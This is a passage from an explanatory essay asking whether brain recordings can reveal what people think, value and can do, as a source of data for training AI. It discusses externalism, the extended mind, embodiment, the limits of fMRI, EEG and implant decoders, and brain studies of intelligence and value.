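Real rules on consent differ in similar ways. Under European data protection law, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Under England's organ donation rules, most adults who have not opted out count as having consented.

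The recordings do not show which country's rule determines what a reviewer means by "consent". Suppose a project collects 1,000 judgements, half from each country, and 200 of them, also split evenly, are about boxes that were already ticked. A decoder that receives only the recordings has to treat those 200 alike. Whether it classes them as consent or not, it will be wrong by the local standard in 100 cases, or 10% of the total. A better scanner could not reduce these errors, but noting each reviewer's country could eliminate them.

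This holds even though no two people have perfectly matching brains, because a rule that a reviewer has never read or heard about leaves no trace in her brain. A decoder might guess her country from other signs, such as how her brain responds to her native language, but it would still have to learn the country's rule from somewhere else.

Button presses have the same gap, since both reviewers press "accurate". The example therefore gives no reason to prefer these two reviewers' behaviour to their brain data. To close the gap, the project would have to add the guidelines that apply to each reviewer, the date and place, and any corrections she later accepts. It should also ask whether she means to apply the official standard or her own, because only a reviewer who means to follow the official one is in the same position as Burge's patient.

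The argument is less clear for the word "fair". Suppose one community calls equal shares fair, while another calls shares fair when they match each person's effort. The two communities might mean different things by the word, or they might mean the same thing and disagree about what is fair. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a "Moral Twin Earth" where people apply "good" and "right" by a different moral theory from ours. They thought most of us would see a moral disagreement with those people, whereas we see no disagreement between Oscar and his counterpart about water. A reviewer is also likely to let a dictionary settle what counts as arthritis, but not what counts as fair. If two reviewers with matching brains mean the same thing by "fair", the argument doesn't refute the brain-only claim for that word, but we still can't tell from a brain recording whose standard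 a model ought to follow.

People who move between communities raise a further difficulty. Paul Boghossian imagined someone who is switched to Twin Earth without knowing it. Externalists generally accept that after long enough there, this person's word "water" would come to refer to XYZ, though nothing would seem different to them. Boghossian meant this as an objection to externalism, because people ordinarily seem to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. Burge replied that the person can still know "I am thinking that water is wet", because this thought takes its content from the thought it describes, whatever that thought is about. Even if this reply works, it does not give the person a way to notice the change. A reviewer who moved from the first country to the second might likewise come to mean something different by "consent" without being able to report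 it, so a project would need to know where she had lived as well as what she said.

### Notebooks and other people

A thought can depend on things outside the head and still occur inside it. Davidson compared a thought to a sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as a sunburn only because the sun caused it. An identical burn from a lamp would not be a sunburn. A review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar correction to Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". According to the review, meanings are in the head, but what they are depends partly on things outside it.

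Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that parts of the world can be parts of a mind. They describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and also sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. If that is right, someone who secretly changed the address in the notebook would change one of Otto's beliefs without affecting his brain, and the brain-only claim would fail again.

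Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses a cause with a part. A metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, but that doesn't mean the bending extends into the room. In the same way, the notebook affects what Otto thinks without being part of his thinking. They would say that Otto at first believes only that the museum's address is in his notebook, and that he comes to believe the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads the address.

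Their objection is a good one against anyone who infers that something is part of a mind merely because it interacts closely with one. But Clark and Chalmers also rely on the claim that the notebook plays the role of a memory, and the room doesn't play that role for the strip. Critics can reply that the roles differ, for example because Otto has to read his notebook and Inga doesn't have to read her memory. Where to draw the boundary of Otto's mind may partly be a matter of choice. Wherever it is drawn, an observer would have to look in the notebook to know which street he would walk to.

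Expertise can also be spread over several people and their tools. Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship and described it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and measured the direction of each one. They telephoned these directions to a crew member who logged them, and another drew a line on the chart for each landmark. Two lines cross at the ship's position, and the crew could check the result with a third. They repeated this every few minutes, and no single member did the whole calculation.

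The ship's main compass once failed as the ship was entering harbour. To get each direction, the crew now had to add up four numbers, including two corrections for errors in the magnetic compass. After some confusion, they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the arithmetic, which none of them had planned. Hutchins concluded that the crew and its instruments form a system with abilities that no member has alone.

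A perfect recording of brain activity in the person drawing the lines would omit the landmarks' positions, which are on the chart, and the skill of the people sighting them. This would be true even if only the sailors think, as Adams and Aizawa could reply. A radiologist may also depend on earlier scans, notes from the referring doctor and a colleague's second opinion. A model trained on her brain activity would need these too, and a hospital already keeps most of them as records.

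### How the body shapes thought

Embodiment is the thesis that the body shapes how the brain works. It concerns how thinking happens, whereas externalism concerns what thoughts are about. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an essay in favour of embodiment, argues that neuroscientists too often study the brain as if it received and sent abstract information. One of its examples is a dead trout that undulates in a current and then surges upstream towards a rock. The swirling water behind the rock moves the trout's flexible body without any help from its brain.

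The trout example suggests a correction to Donoso's principle that brain activity (B) determines a person's actions (A). The brain moves joints indirectly, by sending signals to muscles, and the same signals move a tired arm and a rested one differently. A therefore depends on the body as well as on B. This matters for a surgeon's hand movements, though hardly at all for pressing a button.

The brain-only claim can still hold despite this correction, because it is about thoughts, not movements. If a racing heart makes a reviewer harsher, it presumably does so by changing her brain, and her brain may still determine what she judges at that moment. Like Otto's notebook, the heart can affect her thinking without being part of it.

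Downes (2026), in *How your brain and body work together to shape experience*, discusses the view that a brain in a vat, an imaginary brain kept alive without a body, would lack the heartbeat, breathing and stomach rhythms that help groups of neurons to organise. He accepts that the rhythms matter, but points out that the philosophers' vat supplies every signal a body would send. Since the signals are physical, he argues, people could emulate them. On this argument, a mind does not need a living body, but whoever builds the vat has to know about rhythms such as the heartbeat in order to reproduce them.

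In a November 2026 debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault disagreed about whether AI models that predict brain activity also help to explain it, and whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on such models, which they train on large amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink each released or began building one in 2026.

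Brunton has argued that the future of the field is embodied. The proposal to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, which Mineault helped write, also recommends simulating animals with both brains and bodies. Both researchers therefore seem to agree that bodies are worth modelling, and the dispute is over whether understanding requires a body.

The answer probably depends on what a researcher wants to understand. *Breaking the jar* gives the example of walking in fruit flies. Circuits in the fly's nerve cord can produce the rhythm of walking by themselves, but on uneven ground the fly has to combine that rhythm with signals from its legs, and those signals depend on how the legs are built and what they touch. A model of the nerve cord alone would leave out this feedback. When a person sits still and judges a chatbot's reply, feedback from the body is likely to matter much less, and researchers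 who suspect it does matter can record pulse and breathing cheaply.

### A function with more inputs

The simplest repair is to give the function more inputs. If M is a person's mental state, the brain-only claim is that M = f(brain), where "brain" covers both structure and activity. Oscar and his counterpart, or the two versions of Burge's patient, would require f to give two outputs for one input. The repaired version is

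M = f(brain, body, surroundings).

The two Oscars now differ in the third input, so f can assign them different thoughts. This version fits the dependence claim, or supervenience. People who disagree about where the mind ends can also accept it, because Otto's notebook can be an input whether or not it is part of his mind.

A project that records only brains can sometimes safely leave out the other inputs. If all the reviewers work in one country under one set of rules, and the finished model will be used only there, the surroundings hardly vary and a decoder can treat them as fixed. This no longer holds when developers pool recordings from several countries or use the model in a new one. Their usual checks might not reveal the problem, because a decoder could still predict every button press correctly even if the word on the button covered different acts in different countries.

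Recording the surroundings is hard because they have no clear limit. A project has to guess which facts matter, and some may be discovered only later. In 1750, for example, nobody could have recorded the fact about water that distinguished Oscar from his counterpart. If lawmakers changed the definition of consent next year, the old recordings would stay the same, but someone would have to check whether the verdicts attached to them still applied.

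The repair also weakens the case for using brain data to capture what people never write down. Other people have already written down what "consent" covers in a particular country, in laws, guidelines and court decisions, and AI models can already learn from those texts. In Donoso's notation, the information is missing from the reviewer's B but present in other people's A. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to pay a lawyer to annotate the summaries than to buy a more precise scanner.

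## What brain measurements reveal about thought and intelligence

The readout claim is that the recordings people can make (B*) keep the information in brain activity (B) that matters about thought, values and skill. No single experiment can settle it, because the answer may differ between instruments and between kinds of information. For example, a recording might preserve the words someone is silently rehearsing but not how well they reason.

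### What a recording loses

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one number for each block at each time step. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) analysed scans of American children in which each voxel was 2.4 millimetres wide and was measured every 0.8 seconds. A block of cortex that size contains several hundred thousand neurons, and each can fire many times between measurements. The blood-oxygen signal that the scanner measures peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it.

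Better software cannot restore what the scanner failed to record. Information theory has a precise version of this point, called the data-processing inequality. Let M be a person's mental state and D the output of a decoder. I(M; D) is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits that D reveals about M, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If the recording depends on M only through the brain, and the decoder's output depends on M only through the recording, then

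I(M; D) ≤ I(M; B*) ≤ I(M; B).

Each step can lose information about the mind but cannot add any.

For example, suppose a rater finds half of a chatbot's replies fair and half unfair, so each verdict carries one bit of information. Suppose a brain recording gives only a "fair" or "unfair" signal, which matches her verdict 80% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The recording then carries 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.28 bits, of information about her verdict on each reply. No decoder can extract more than that from the recording alone, whereas she can convey the whole bit by pressing a button.

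The inequality does allow a good decoder to find information that a worse one missed, as Barbosa and colleagues did when they found the second remembered angle in old EEG recordings. It also allows researchers to gain information by scanning the same person again, since a second scan is new data. Finally, a decoder can draw on knowledge from elsewhere. If K is everything a language model has learned about how sentences usually go, the limit becomes

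I(M; D) ≤ I(M; B*, K).

A decoder that includes a language model can produce much better sentences than the brain recording alone would allow, so good sentences are not enough to show that the recording contained much information.

### Reasoning backwards from an active region

In a typical imaging experiment, researchers give people a task, such as choosing between snacks, and look for brain regions that respond. In reverse inference, a researcher sees a region respond and concludes that the person was in the mental state associated with that region. Russ Poldrack warned in 2006 that this reasoning often fails, because the same region can respond during many different mental processes.

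*When fixing problems kills personal development* describes a well-known case in which many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of cognitive conflict, such as being pulled towards two different answers. Later work showed that physical and mental effort activate the same area even without conflict.

*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* expresses the problem with Bayes' rule:

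P(state | response) = P(response | state) × P(state) / P(response).

The left side is the probability that the person was in the mental state, given that the region responded. Suppose a region responds in 80% of trials in which people are working out what something is worth (valuation) and in 30% of other trials. If 50 out of 100 trials involve valuation, the region will respond in 40 of those and 15 of the others, so a response raises the probability of valuation from 50% to 40/55, or about 73%. If only 20 trials involve valuation, the region will respond in 16 of those and 24 of the others, so a response raises the probability from 20% to 40%, which still leaves valuation less likely than not.

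The starting probability that someone is thinking about value depends on the task. In an experiment about choosing snacks, a researcher can be fairly sure of this before looking at any scans. The same brain region would be much less informative in ordinary work. If 5% of the moments in a rater's day involve valuation, a response in that region raises the probability of valuation to just 12%. A developer who tests a decoder on a balanced set of examples could badly overestimate how often it will be right in use.

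If a more selective region responded in only 5% of the other trials, a response would raise the probability that the mental function was involved from 50% to 94%, or from 20% to 80%. But *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* points out that some brain structures are active in many tasks, so their activity is weak evidence of which mental function is involved.

Combining regions can also help if they make different mistakes. Two regions like the first one, with independent errors, would together raise the probability from 20% to 64%. If the two always responded together, it would stay at 40%. Modern decoders combine thousands of voxels, so they can succeed where a single region would fail. *When fixing problems kills personal development* is therefore right to call a blanket rejection of reverse inference too pessimistic. A decoder also infers mental states from brain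 activity, but researchers can measure how often it is wrong.

### Decoding heard and silent speech

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues built the first fMRI decoder that produced continuous language rather than picking from a short list of words. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, they recorded three people listening to 16 hours of spoken stories and built a separate decoder for each. A single fMRI image covers several words, so the decoder could not translate the recording word by word. Instead, it repeated three steps:

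1. A language model proposed several ways in which the text might continue.
2. A second model, fitted to that person's recordings, predicted the brain response that each version would produce.
3. The decoder kept the versions whose predicted responses best matched the actual recording.

The decoder's output often captured the meaning of a passage but not its wording. When a speaker said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. Measured word by word, its error rate was above 90%. The decoder also worked to some extent when people imagined telling a story or watched silent films.

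The decoder needed the person's cooperation for both training and use. Decoders trained on other people performed barely above chance, and participants could spoil the results by silently counting, naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Huth and Tang (2025) trained decoders on other people and transferred them to a new participant by matching how the different brains responded to the same material, which could be silent films. The new participant no longer had to listen to hours of stories to train the decoder, but still had to lie in a scanner and pay attention.

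Faster instruments have also improved decoding without surgery. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, to study 723 people as they read or heard a total of five million words. Words were easier to decode from MEG than from EEG, and from reading than from listening. Accuracy kept improving with more data, which suggests that earlier decoders had not reached the limit set by the recordings.

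Electrodes inside the brain give much more accurate results. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with four people whose speech was severely impaired by motor neurone disease or a stroke. Each had between two and six small arrays of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three participants silently said sentences that appeared on a screen while a decoder turned the signals into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and error rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

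These participants were deliberately forming words for a machine to read, but Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the electrodes would pick up thoughts that people had not been told to put into words. They asked participants to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when participants were asked to think about something, but the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish the phrases, because they could not tell whether they matched the participants' thoughts.

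Another of their experiments shows that what electrodes detect can depend on the form a thought takes. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and, after a delay, moved a joystick in those directions. The electrodes revealed the directions during the delay, apparently because the participant was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". When the participant had to remember a drawing made of three lines instead, the same electrodes did not reveal the directions. The researchers then repeated the arrow task, asking the participant to use either a verbal or a visual strategy. The participant remembered every sequence with both, but the signal was stronger with the verbal one. Someone judging memory by these electrodes alone could have wrongly concluded that a person using the visual strategy remembered less.

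### Decoding pictures and scenes

Image decoders usually translate an fMRI recording into a list of numbers that an AI model uses to describe pictures, then pass those numbers to an image generator. MindEye, a 2023 system, used this method to reconstruct photographs that people were looking at. Later versions learned from several people's recordings before adapting to a new person. The recording might indicate a giraffe on grass, while the generator supplies a plausible pattern of spots.

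Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, tried to limit such additions. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner. Horikawa used a language model to turn written captions of the videos into numbers that represent their meaning, then trained linear decoders to predict those numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, the method started from a meaningless placeholder. Over 100 rounds, a second language model suggested changes to the words, and the method kept the versions whose numbers best matched those decoded from the brain.

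The resulting descriptions matched the correct video among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. When people recalled the videos with nothing on the screen, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best participants. These figures average five scans of each video or memory, though Horikawa also got understandable descriptions from single scans.

The training captions limited which aspects of mental life the decoder could describe. Horikawa had told the caption writers to describe what was visible and leave out their emotional reactions, so the decoded descriptions rarely mentioned impressions or feelings. The participants may well have found some videos funny or disturbing, and their brain activity may have reflected this, but the decoder had no examples to learn it from.

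### What the language model contributes

A brain decoder that uses a language model can get an unusual thought wrong even when the brain recording favors the right word. Suppose a person hears "she poured a cup of coffee". After "a cup of", the language model gives "tea" a 90% chance and "coffee" a 10% chance. Suppose also that the brain recording is twice as likely if the word was "coffee" as if it was "tea". By Bayes' rule, the probability of "coffee" rises from 10% to only 18%, so the decoder still prints "tea".

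Researchers can estimate how much the language model contributes to the output by changing the brain data or the training text and seeing how the output changes. When Horikawa scrambled the captions used to train the decoders, the method produced incoherent strings of words, although many of the words still fitted the videos. If the language model had been imposing grammar on whatever it received, the output should have stayed fluent. Scrambling the words of finished descriptions also made them match the brain data less well, which suggests that the recordings contained some information about who did what to whom.

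But the videos mostly showed ordinary scenes. Horikawa acknowledges that the method might rely on typical relationships and proposes testing it on unusual ones, such as a man biting a dog. He concludes that decoded descriptions are a translation shaped by the method's assumptions rather than a "pure readout" of the brain.

In *MindAlign* (Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida, 2026), five people looked at photographs and silently described them in Japanese while fMRI recorded their brain activity. A decoder received both the recording and the photograph, and used an existing AI model to write a description. The researchers scored its similarity to the person's own written description with BERTScore, on which even loosely related sentences can score about 0.7. They also replaced the brain data with random noise.

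| Input for the participant with the best results | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Photograph only, model not adapted to the task | 0.694 |
| Photograph and random noise, adapted model | 0.736 |
| Photograph and real brain data, adapted model | 0.780 |

For this participant, about half of the improvement over the original model remained when noise replaced the brain data. That half probably came from adapting the model to the way people described pictures in this experiment. Real brain data added another 0.044 for this participant, and the gain from it ranged from 0.017 to 0.044 across all five participants.

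Even that may overstate how much inner speech contributed. Given a photograph of a bird and random noise, the adapted model sometimes described a sofa or a laptop, so the noise seems to have caused errors. The model might have scored better with real brain data just because the data indicated that the picture showed a bird, which the participant's visual system would register without any silent description. A fairer control would use a real recording of the same person looking at a similar picture but describing it differently.

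The share of a decoder's output that comes from its language model varies with the instrument, the task and the sentence. Changing the model can also change the result when the recordings stay the same. Sato and Kobayashi (2025), in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*, tried three other language models in Tang and colleagues' decoder to improve its accuracy. If a better model raises the score, the increase is not evidence that the scanner captured more of the person's thoughts.

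### TRIBE v2 and predicted brain activity

An encoding model predicts a brain recording from what the person saw or heard, which is the reverse of decoding. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, an encoding model that Meta released in March 2026. Existing AI models convert video, sound and text into numbers, and TRIBE v2 learns to convert those numbers into predicted fMRI activity across the brain. The researchers used about 1,118 hours of recordings from 720 people. They trained the model on 25 people who had each spent many hours in a scanner, and tested it on the other 695.

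On the test data with the clearest signals, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical participant's own recording. Each person's recording contains noise and individual quirks that largely cancel out in the average, so a model can match the average more closely than most people's recordings do without predicting any individual well. Further training on up to an hour of data from each new person improved the individual predictions.

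In simulations of classic experiments, the model also correctly predicted which brain areas respond more to faces, places, bodies and written characters, and that sentences activate the left hemisphere more than lists of words do. Its accuracy rose steadily with more training data, without levelling off.

An outside test gave more mixed results. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) simulated an experiment in which people had looked at bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts, in colour and in grey. TRIBE v2 predicted the correct direction for 11 of 14 reported effects, while guessing would get 7 on average. Most of the agreement was in visual areas.

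TRIBE v2's predictions of brain activity depend only on its training and the material it receives, which limits its use as a cheap, scanner-free source of brain data for training AI. If two raters read the same reply and one thinks it fair while the other thinks it unfair, the standard model predicts the same brain activity for both. The predicted recording is g(S), where S is the reply, so it contains no information about a particular rater's verdict that S does not. Training the model further on each rater would give each her own version of g, which could capture stable differences between them, but not a doubt that occurred to one of them this morning.

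Simulated recordings could still carry some information about how human brains typically respond, because TRIBE v2 was trained on real people's brain recordings. However, d'Ascoli and colleagues say that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not yet model how brains produce behaviour. Raters have to reach a verdict and act on it.

### Decodable, used and understood

*Decoding the Brain* (2019), by Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein, disputes many neuroscientists' assumption that if a decoder can extract some information from a brain region, the region probably represents that information. The paper argues that a decoder exploits any difference in activity that helps it sort its examples, whether or not the rest of the brain uses that difference. Similarly, someone can tell from the noise of a laptop's fan that the laptop is working hard, even though the laptop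 does not use the noise to do its work.

Comparing the recordings with behaviour can help show whether the brain itself uses the information a decoder finds. If people respond more slowly or make more mistakes when their brain activity is close to the decoder's dividing line between two categories, the brain is more likely to be using that information. Changing the activity gives stronger evidence. For example, the researchers who shone light on labelled neurons in mice showed that activating those cells made the mice freeze.

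Even when the brain uses the decoded activity, researchers can misdescribe what it represents. *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* reports decoders that work both when people look at a picture and when they read a caption. The decoders might work because some brain areas represent a scene's meaning in an abstract form. But the paper's reviewers pointed out that people may picture a scene as they read about it, or silently name what they see in a picture, and either habit would produce overlapping brain activity without any abstract representation.

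A brain decoder can therefore make the same kind of mistake as the reward model that favoured longer replies. If the unfair replies in its training set are also badly written, it could learn to detect the effort of rereading them instead of the reader's disapproval.

Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick argued in 2025 that large AI models can predict brain activity well without explaining it, and that an explanation has to connect the model's computations to the mechanisms that produce the activity. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts such models with Newton's laws, which are compact enough that an adult can use them to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A model with a huge number of parameters may predict brain activity without anyone being able to extract a similarly compact rule from it. The essay compares this to a Jorge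 Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a map as large and detailed as their empire, and nobody finds it useful.

The comparison slightly understates the value of prediction. As the essay also says, an accurate model could help doctors choose which neurons to stimulate even if nobody understood why it worked. An AI developer might likewise be content with a decoder that works, but without an explanation, the developer could judge it only by its past accuracy, which is poor evidence of how it will perform in situations unlike those in the tests.

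### Brain scans and intelligence tests

Researchers can often tell from a brain scan which of 100 videos someone is watching, but they struggle to tell who is good at reasoning. The video is easier to identify because it causes large changes in brain activity that researchers can compare with the same person's responses to other videos. Intelligence is a lasting ability, so to predict it researchers have to compare different people, whose brains also differ in many ways unrelated to intelligence. Much of what a person can do may also not show up in their brain activity at the time, as in the example of the sleeping surgeon.

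Psychologists measure intelligence with tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence is a score for what the tests have in common. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence is the ability to apply what one has learned. These scores only rank people by how well they do on certain tasks, and don't describe what a person knows or values.

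People with bigger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence.

Patterns of activity predict the scores a little better. Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing explanation over performance*, used data from 806 healthy adults who took 12 cognitive tests and had fMRI scans at rest and during seven tasks. They divided the cortex into 100 areas and measured how closely the signals in each of the 4,950 pairs rose and fell together. This is called functional connectivity, although it does not trace the nerve fibres between areas. They trained models on part of the sample and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

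In the main group of 610 people, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.31 for general intelligence, 0.27 for crystallised intelligence and 0.20 for fluid intelligence. A correlation of 0.31 is well above chance but not much use for judging individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On an IQ scale, the prediction would reduce the typical uncertainty about a person's score only from 15 points, the standard deviation, to about 14.3.

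Fluid intelligence was the hardest to predict. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to learn from brain recordings how people cope with unfamiliar situations, although predicting how much of an ability someone has is different from copying that ability.

The information that predicted intelligence scores was spread widely across the brain, and much of it was repeated in different places, so the results did not point to a centre of intelligence. Thiele and colleagues could leave out any one of seven large brain networks without significantly reducing accuracy. In most of the scanning conditions, a single network involved in attention, control or internally directed thought predicted the scores about as well as the whole brain did.

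### Why small studies mislead

Marek and colleagues used three data sets, with a total of about 50,000 people, to test how reliable reported links between brains and abilities were. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a single brain feature and a psychological measure was 0.01, and the largest that held up in a second group was 0.16. Many earlier studies had reported stronger links. Methods that combined many features gave higher correlations than single features did, reaching 0.39 for crystallised intelligence.

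The typical brain imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that a correlation from a sample of that size could be off by as much as 0.52 in either direction (99% confidence interval). Two laboratories could study the same question in the same way and reach opposite conclusions only because they had different participants.

Small studies are also more likely to be published when they greatly overestimate a correlation. With 25 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.40 to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant positive result will be at least four times the true value. A stricter standard makes the exaggeration worse because only larger correlations pass it. Marek and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind need thousands of participants.

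Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) disputed that figure in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, arguing that models combining many brain features can give repeatable results with fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that better study design also makes results more repeatable. But even if a correlation of 0.31 appeared in every study, it would be too weak to predict any one person's ability well.

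The warning about sample size does not apply to every brain study. Marek and colleagues say that small samples can be enough when researchers follow the same people over time, give them a task or study the effects of an injury, because the effects in such studies are usually larger. Horikawa tested each person on many videos, so having only six participants is less of a problem than it would be in a study of intelligence. But six people are still too few to show how well the method would work on people in general.

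### Why weak prediction is compatible with dependence

The claim that intelligence depends on the brain is about a person's complete physical state. An fMRI scan records only a small, noisy part of that state, so it may not predict intelligence well even if the claim is true.

Measurement noise makes the observed correlation between two things weaker than the true one. Marek and colleagues report that the connectivity measurements in their main sample had a reliability of 0.48, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable, and that the cognitive tests had a reliability of 0.90. Even if the true strength of a connection determined the true test score exactly and linearly, the observed correlation would be only √(0.48 × 0.90), or about 0.66. The correlations they found were much lower, so noise cannot fully explain why they were weak.

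Researchers may also be measuring the wrong things, or only some of the right ones. Suppose a test score depends on whether two features of the brain match, and each feature is equally likely to be on or off, whatever the other is:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | high |
| off | on | low |
| on | off | low |
| on | on | high |

The score is a function of the two features, so someone who knew both could predict it perfectly. But each feature alone has zero correlation with the score. A scanner that recorded only the first feature would be useless for predicting intelligence, even though intelligence in this example depends only on the brain.

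A model also needs enough examples to learn the right rule. Thiele and colleagues had 4,950 connections but only 610 people in their main group, and many different rules would fit their data. If different brains can achieve the same score in different ways, as differently tuned circuits can produce the same stomach rhythm in crabs, the rule may be too complicated to learn even with data from thousands of people.

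The same caution applies to personality. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* reports a failed attempt in 2026 to repeat an earlier finding, but does not conclude that personality is unconnected to the brain. To refute the claim that people's abilities depend on their physical state, researchers would need to find two people in the same complete physical state with different abilities. A low correlation does not show that such a pair exists.

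Low correlations are evidence against the readout claim, at least for intelligence and today's scanners. Marek and colleagues put the cost of MRI at about $1,000 an hour. A developer who wanted to know how well someone reasons would learn far more from a reasoning test than from a scan.

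## Whether brain data can determine what a person values

No test of what someone values has right answers the way a reasoning test does. "What someone values" can also mean several things, and a brain recording might contain information about one of them but not the others. Brain data is still appealing because people misreport their values, act against them and change their minds about them.

### A smoker and a cigarette

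Suppose a woman gave up smoking a month ago, and at a party a friend offers her a cigarette. The rest of the evening and the morning after might go like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Reaction | Her eyes go to the packet and her pulse quickens. |
| Want | She feels an urge to smoke. |
| Choice | She takes the cigarette and lights it. |
| Liking | She barely enjoys it. |
| Judgement on reflection | The next morning she thinks it over and still believes she should not smoke. |

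These can differ in other ways too. She could feel the urge and refuse, or take the cigarette out of politeness without any urge. If the dependence claim is true, each of the five is a different function of her physical state and surroundings. One decoder might learn to detect her cravings and another her considered judgements. Their outputs would then differ on whether she values the cigarette, even if both were accurate.

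Button presses have the same ambiguity. A rater who picks the more flattering of two chatbot replies may admit the next day that the other one was better.

A developer who wanted an AI assistant to help the smoker would probably start from her considered judgement. But considered judgements can mislead too. Someone who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may sincerely condemn it after much thought, even though it is harmless and she enjoys it.

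### What value signals respond to

Neuroscientists usually study value by asking people to choose between things or to say what they would pay for them. They most often discuss the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that Chib and colleagues found that activity there rose with the amount people were willing to pay, whether for snacks, trinkets or money. *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value* cites a meta-analysis of 206 studies that linked value to part of the medial prefrontal cortex and to the ventral striatum, a deep brain structure that receives a lot of the chemical messenger dopamine.

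*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes the prefrontal signal as a "common currency" that lets people compare unlike things, such as taking a lunch break and carrying on reading. That would be convenient for training AI, because a reward model also gives everything a single score. But value usually varies together with other factors, and experiments that separate them have found that the same regions respond to those factors too.

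One of these is how much something matters, for good or ill, which researchers call saliency. A large loss and a large gain have opposite values, but both have high saliency. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* measured brain activity in 18 people as they waited for rewards and punishments. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both value and saliency, so a strong response there to a packet of cigarettes could mean that the packet pleases the smoker or that it alarms her. The researchers found an effect of value but not of saliency in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

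Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned 28 people as they considered offers combining money with painful electric shocks. While people looked at an offer, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the offer was worth to them. When they committed to a decision, it tracked their confidence instead. This is encouraging for Donoso's hope of recovering both preference and certainty from brain recordings, but a decoder would have to account for the stage of the decision.

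A more serious problem is that brain activity can depend more on how well an option fits a person's current goal than on how rewarding it is, as Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) found in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*. Earlier experiments could not separate the two because people always had to pick the best option, so the researchers sometimes asked for the worst one instead. They also found separate signals of expected reward, so that information was still available. But if a developer trains a decoder while people pick their favourite replies, then uses it while they look for the most harmful one, the decoder might give the harmful reply the highest score.

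The right interpretation of brain data may also differ between people. Some people compare the overall worth of two options, while others compare one feature at a time, such as the benefits and then the costs. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024) found in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* that activity in the striatum matched whichever strategy best explained each person's choices.

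Concluding that a person values something because one of these regions responds to it is therefore a risky reverse inference. Many of the studies are also small. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) proposes that researchers identify and try to replicate the key findings about the neuropsychology of human values before AI designers rely on them.

### Wanting without liking

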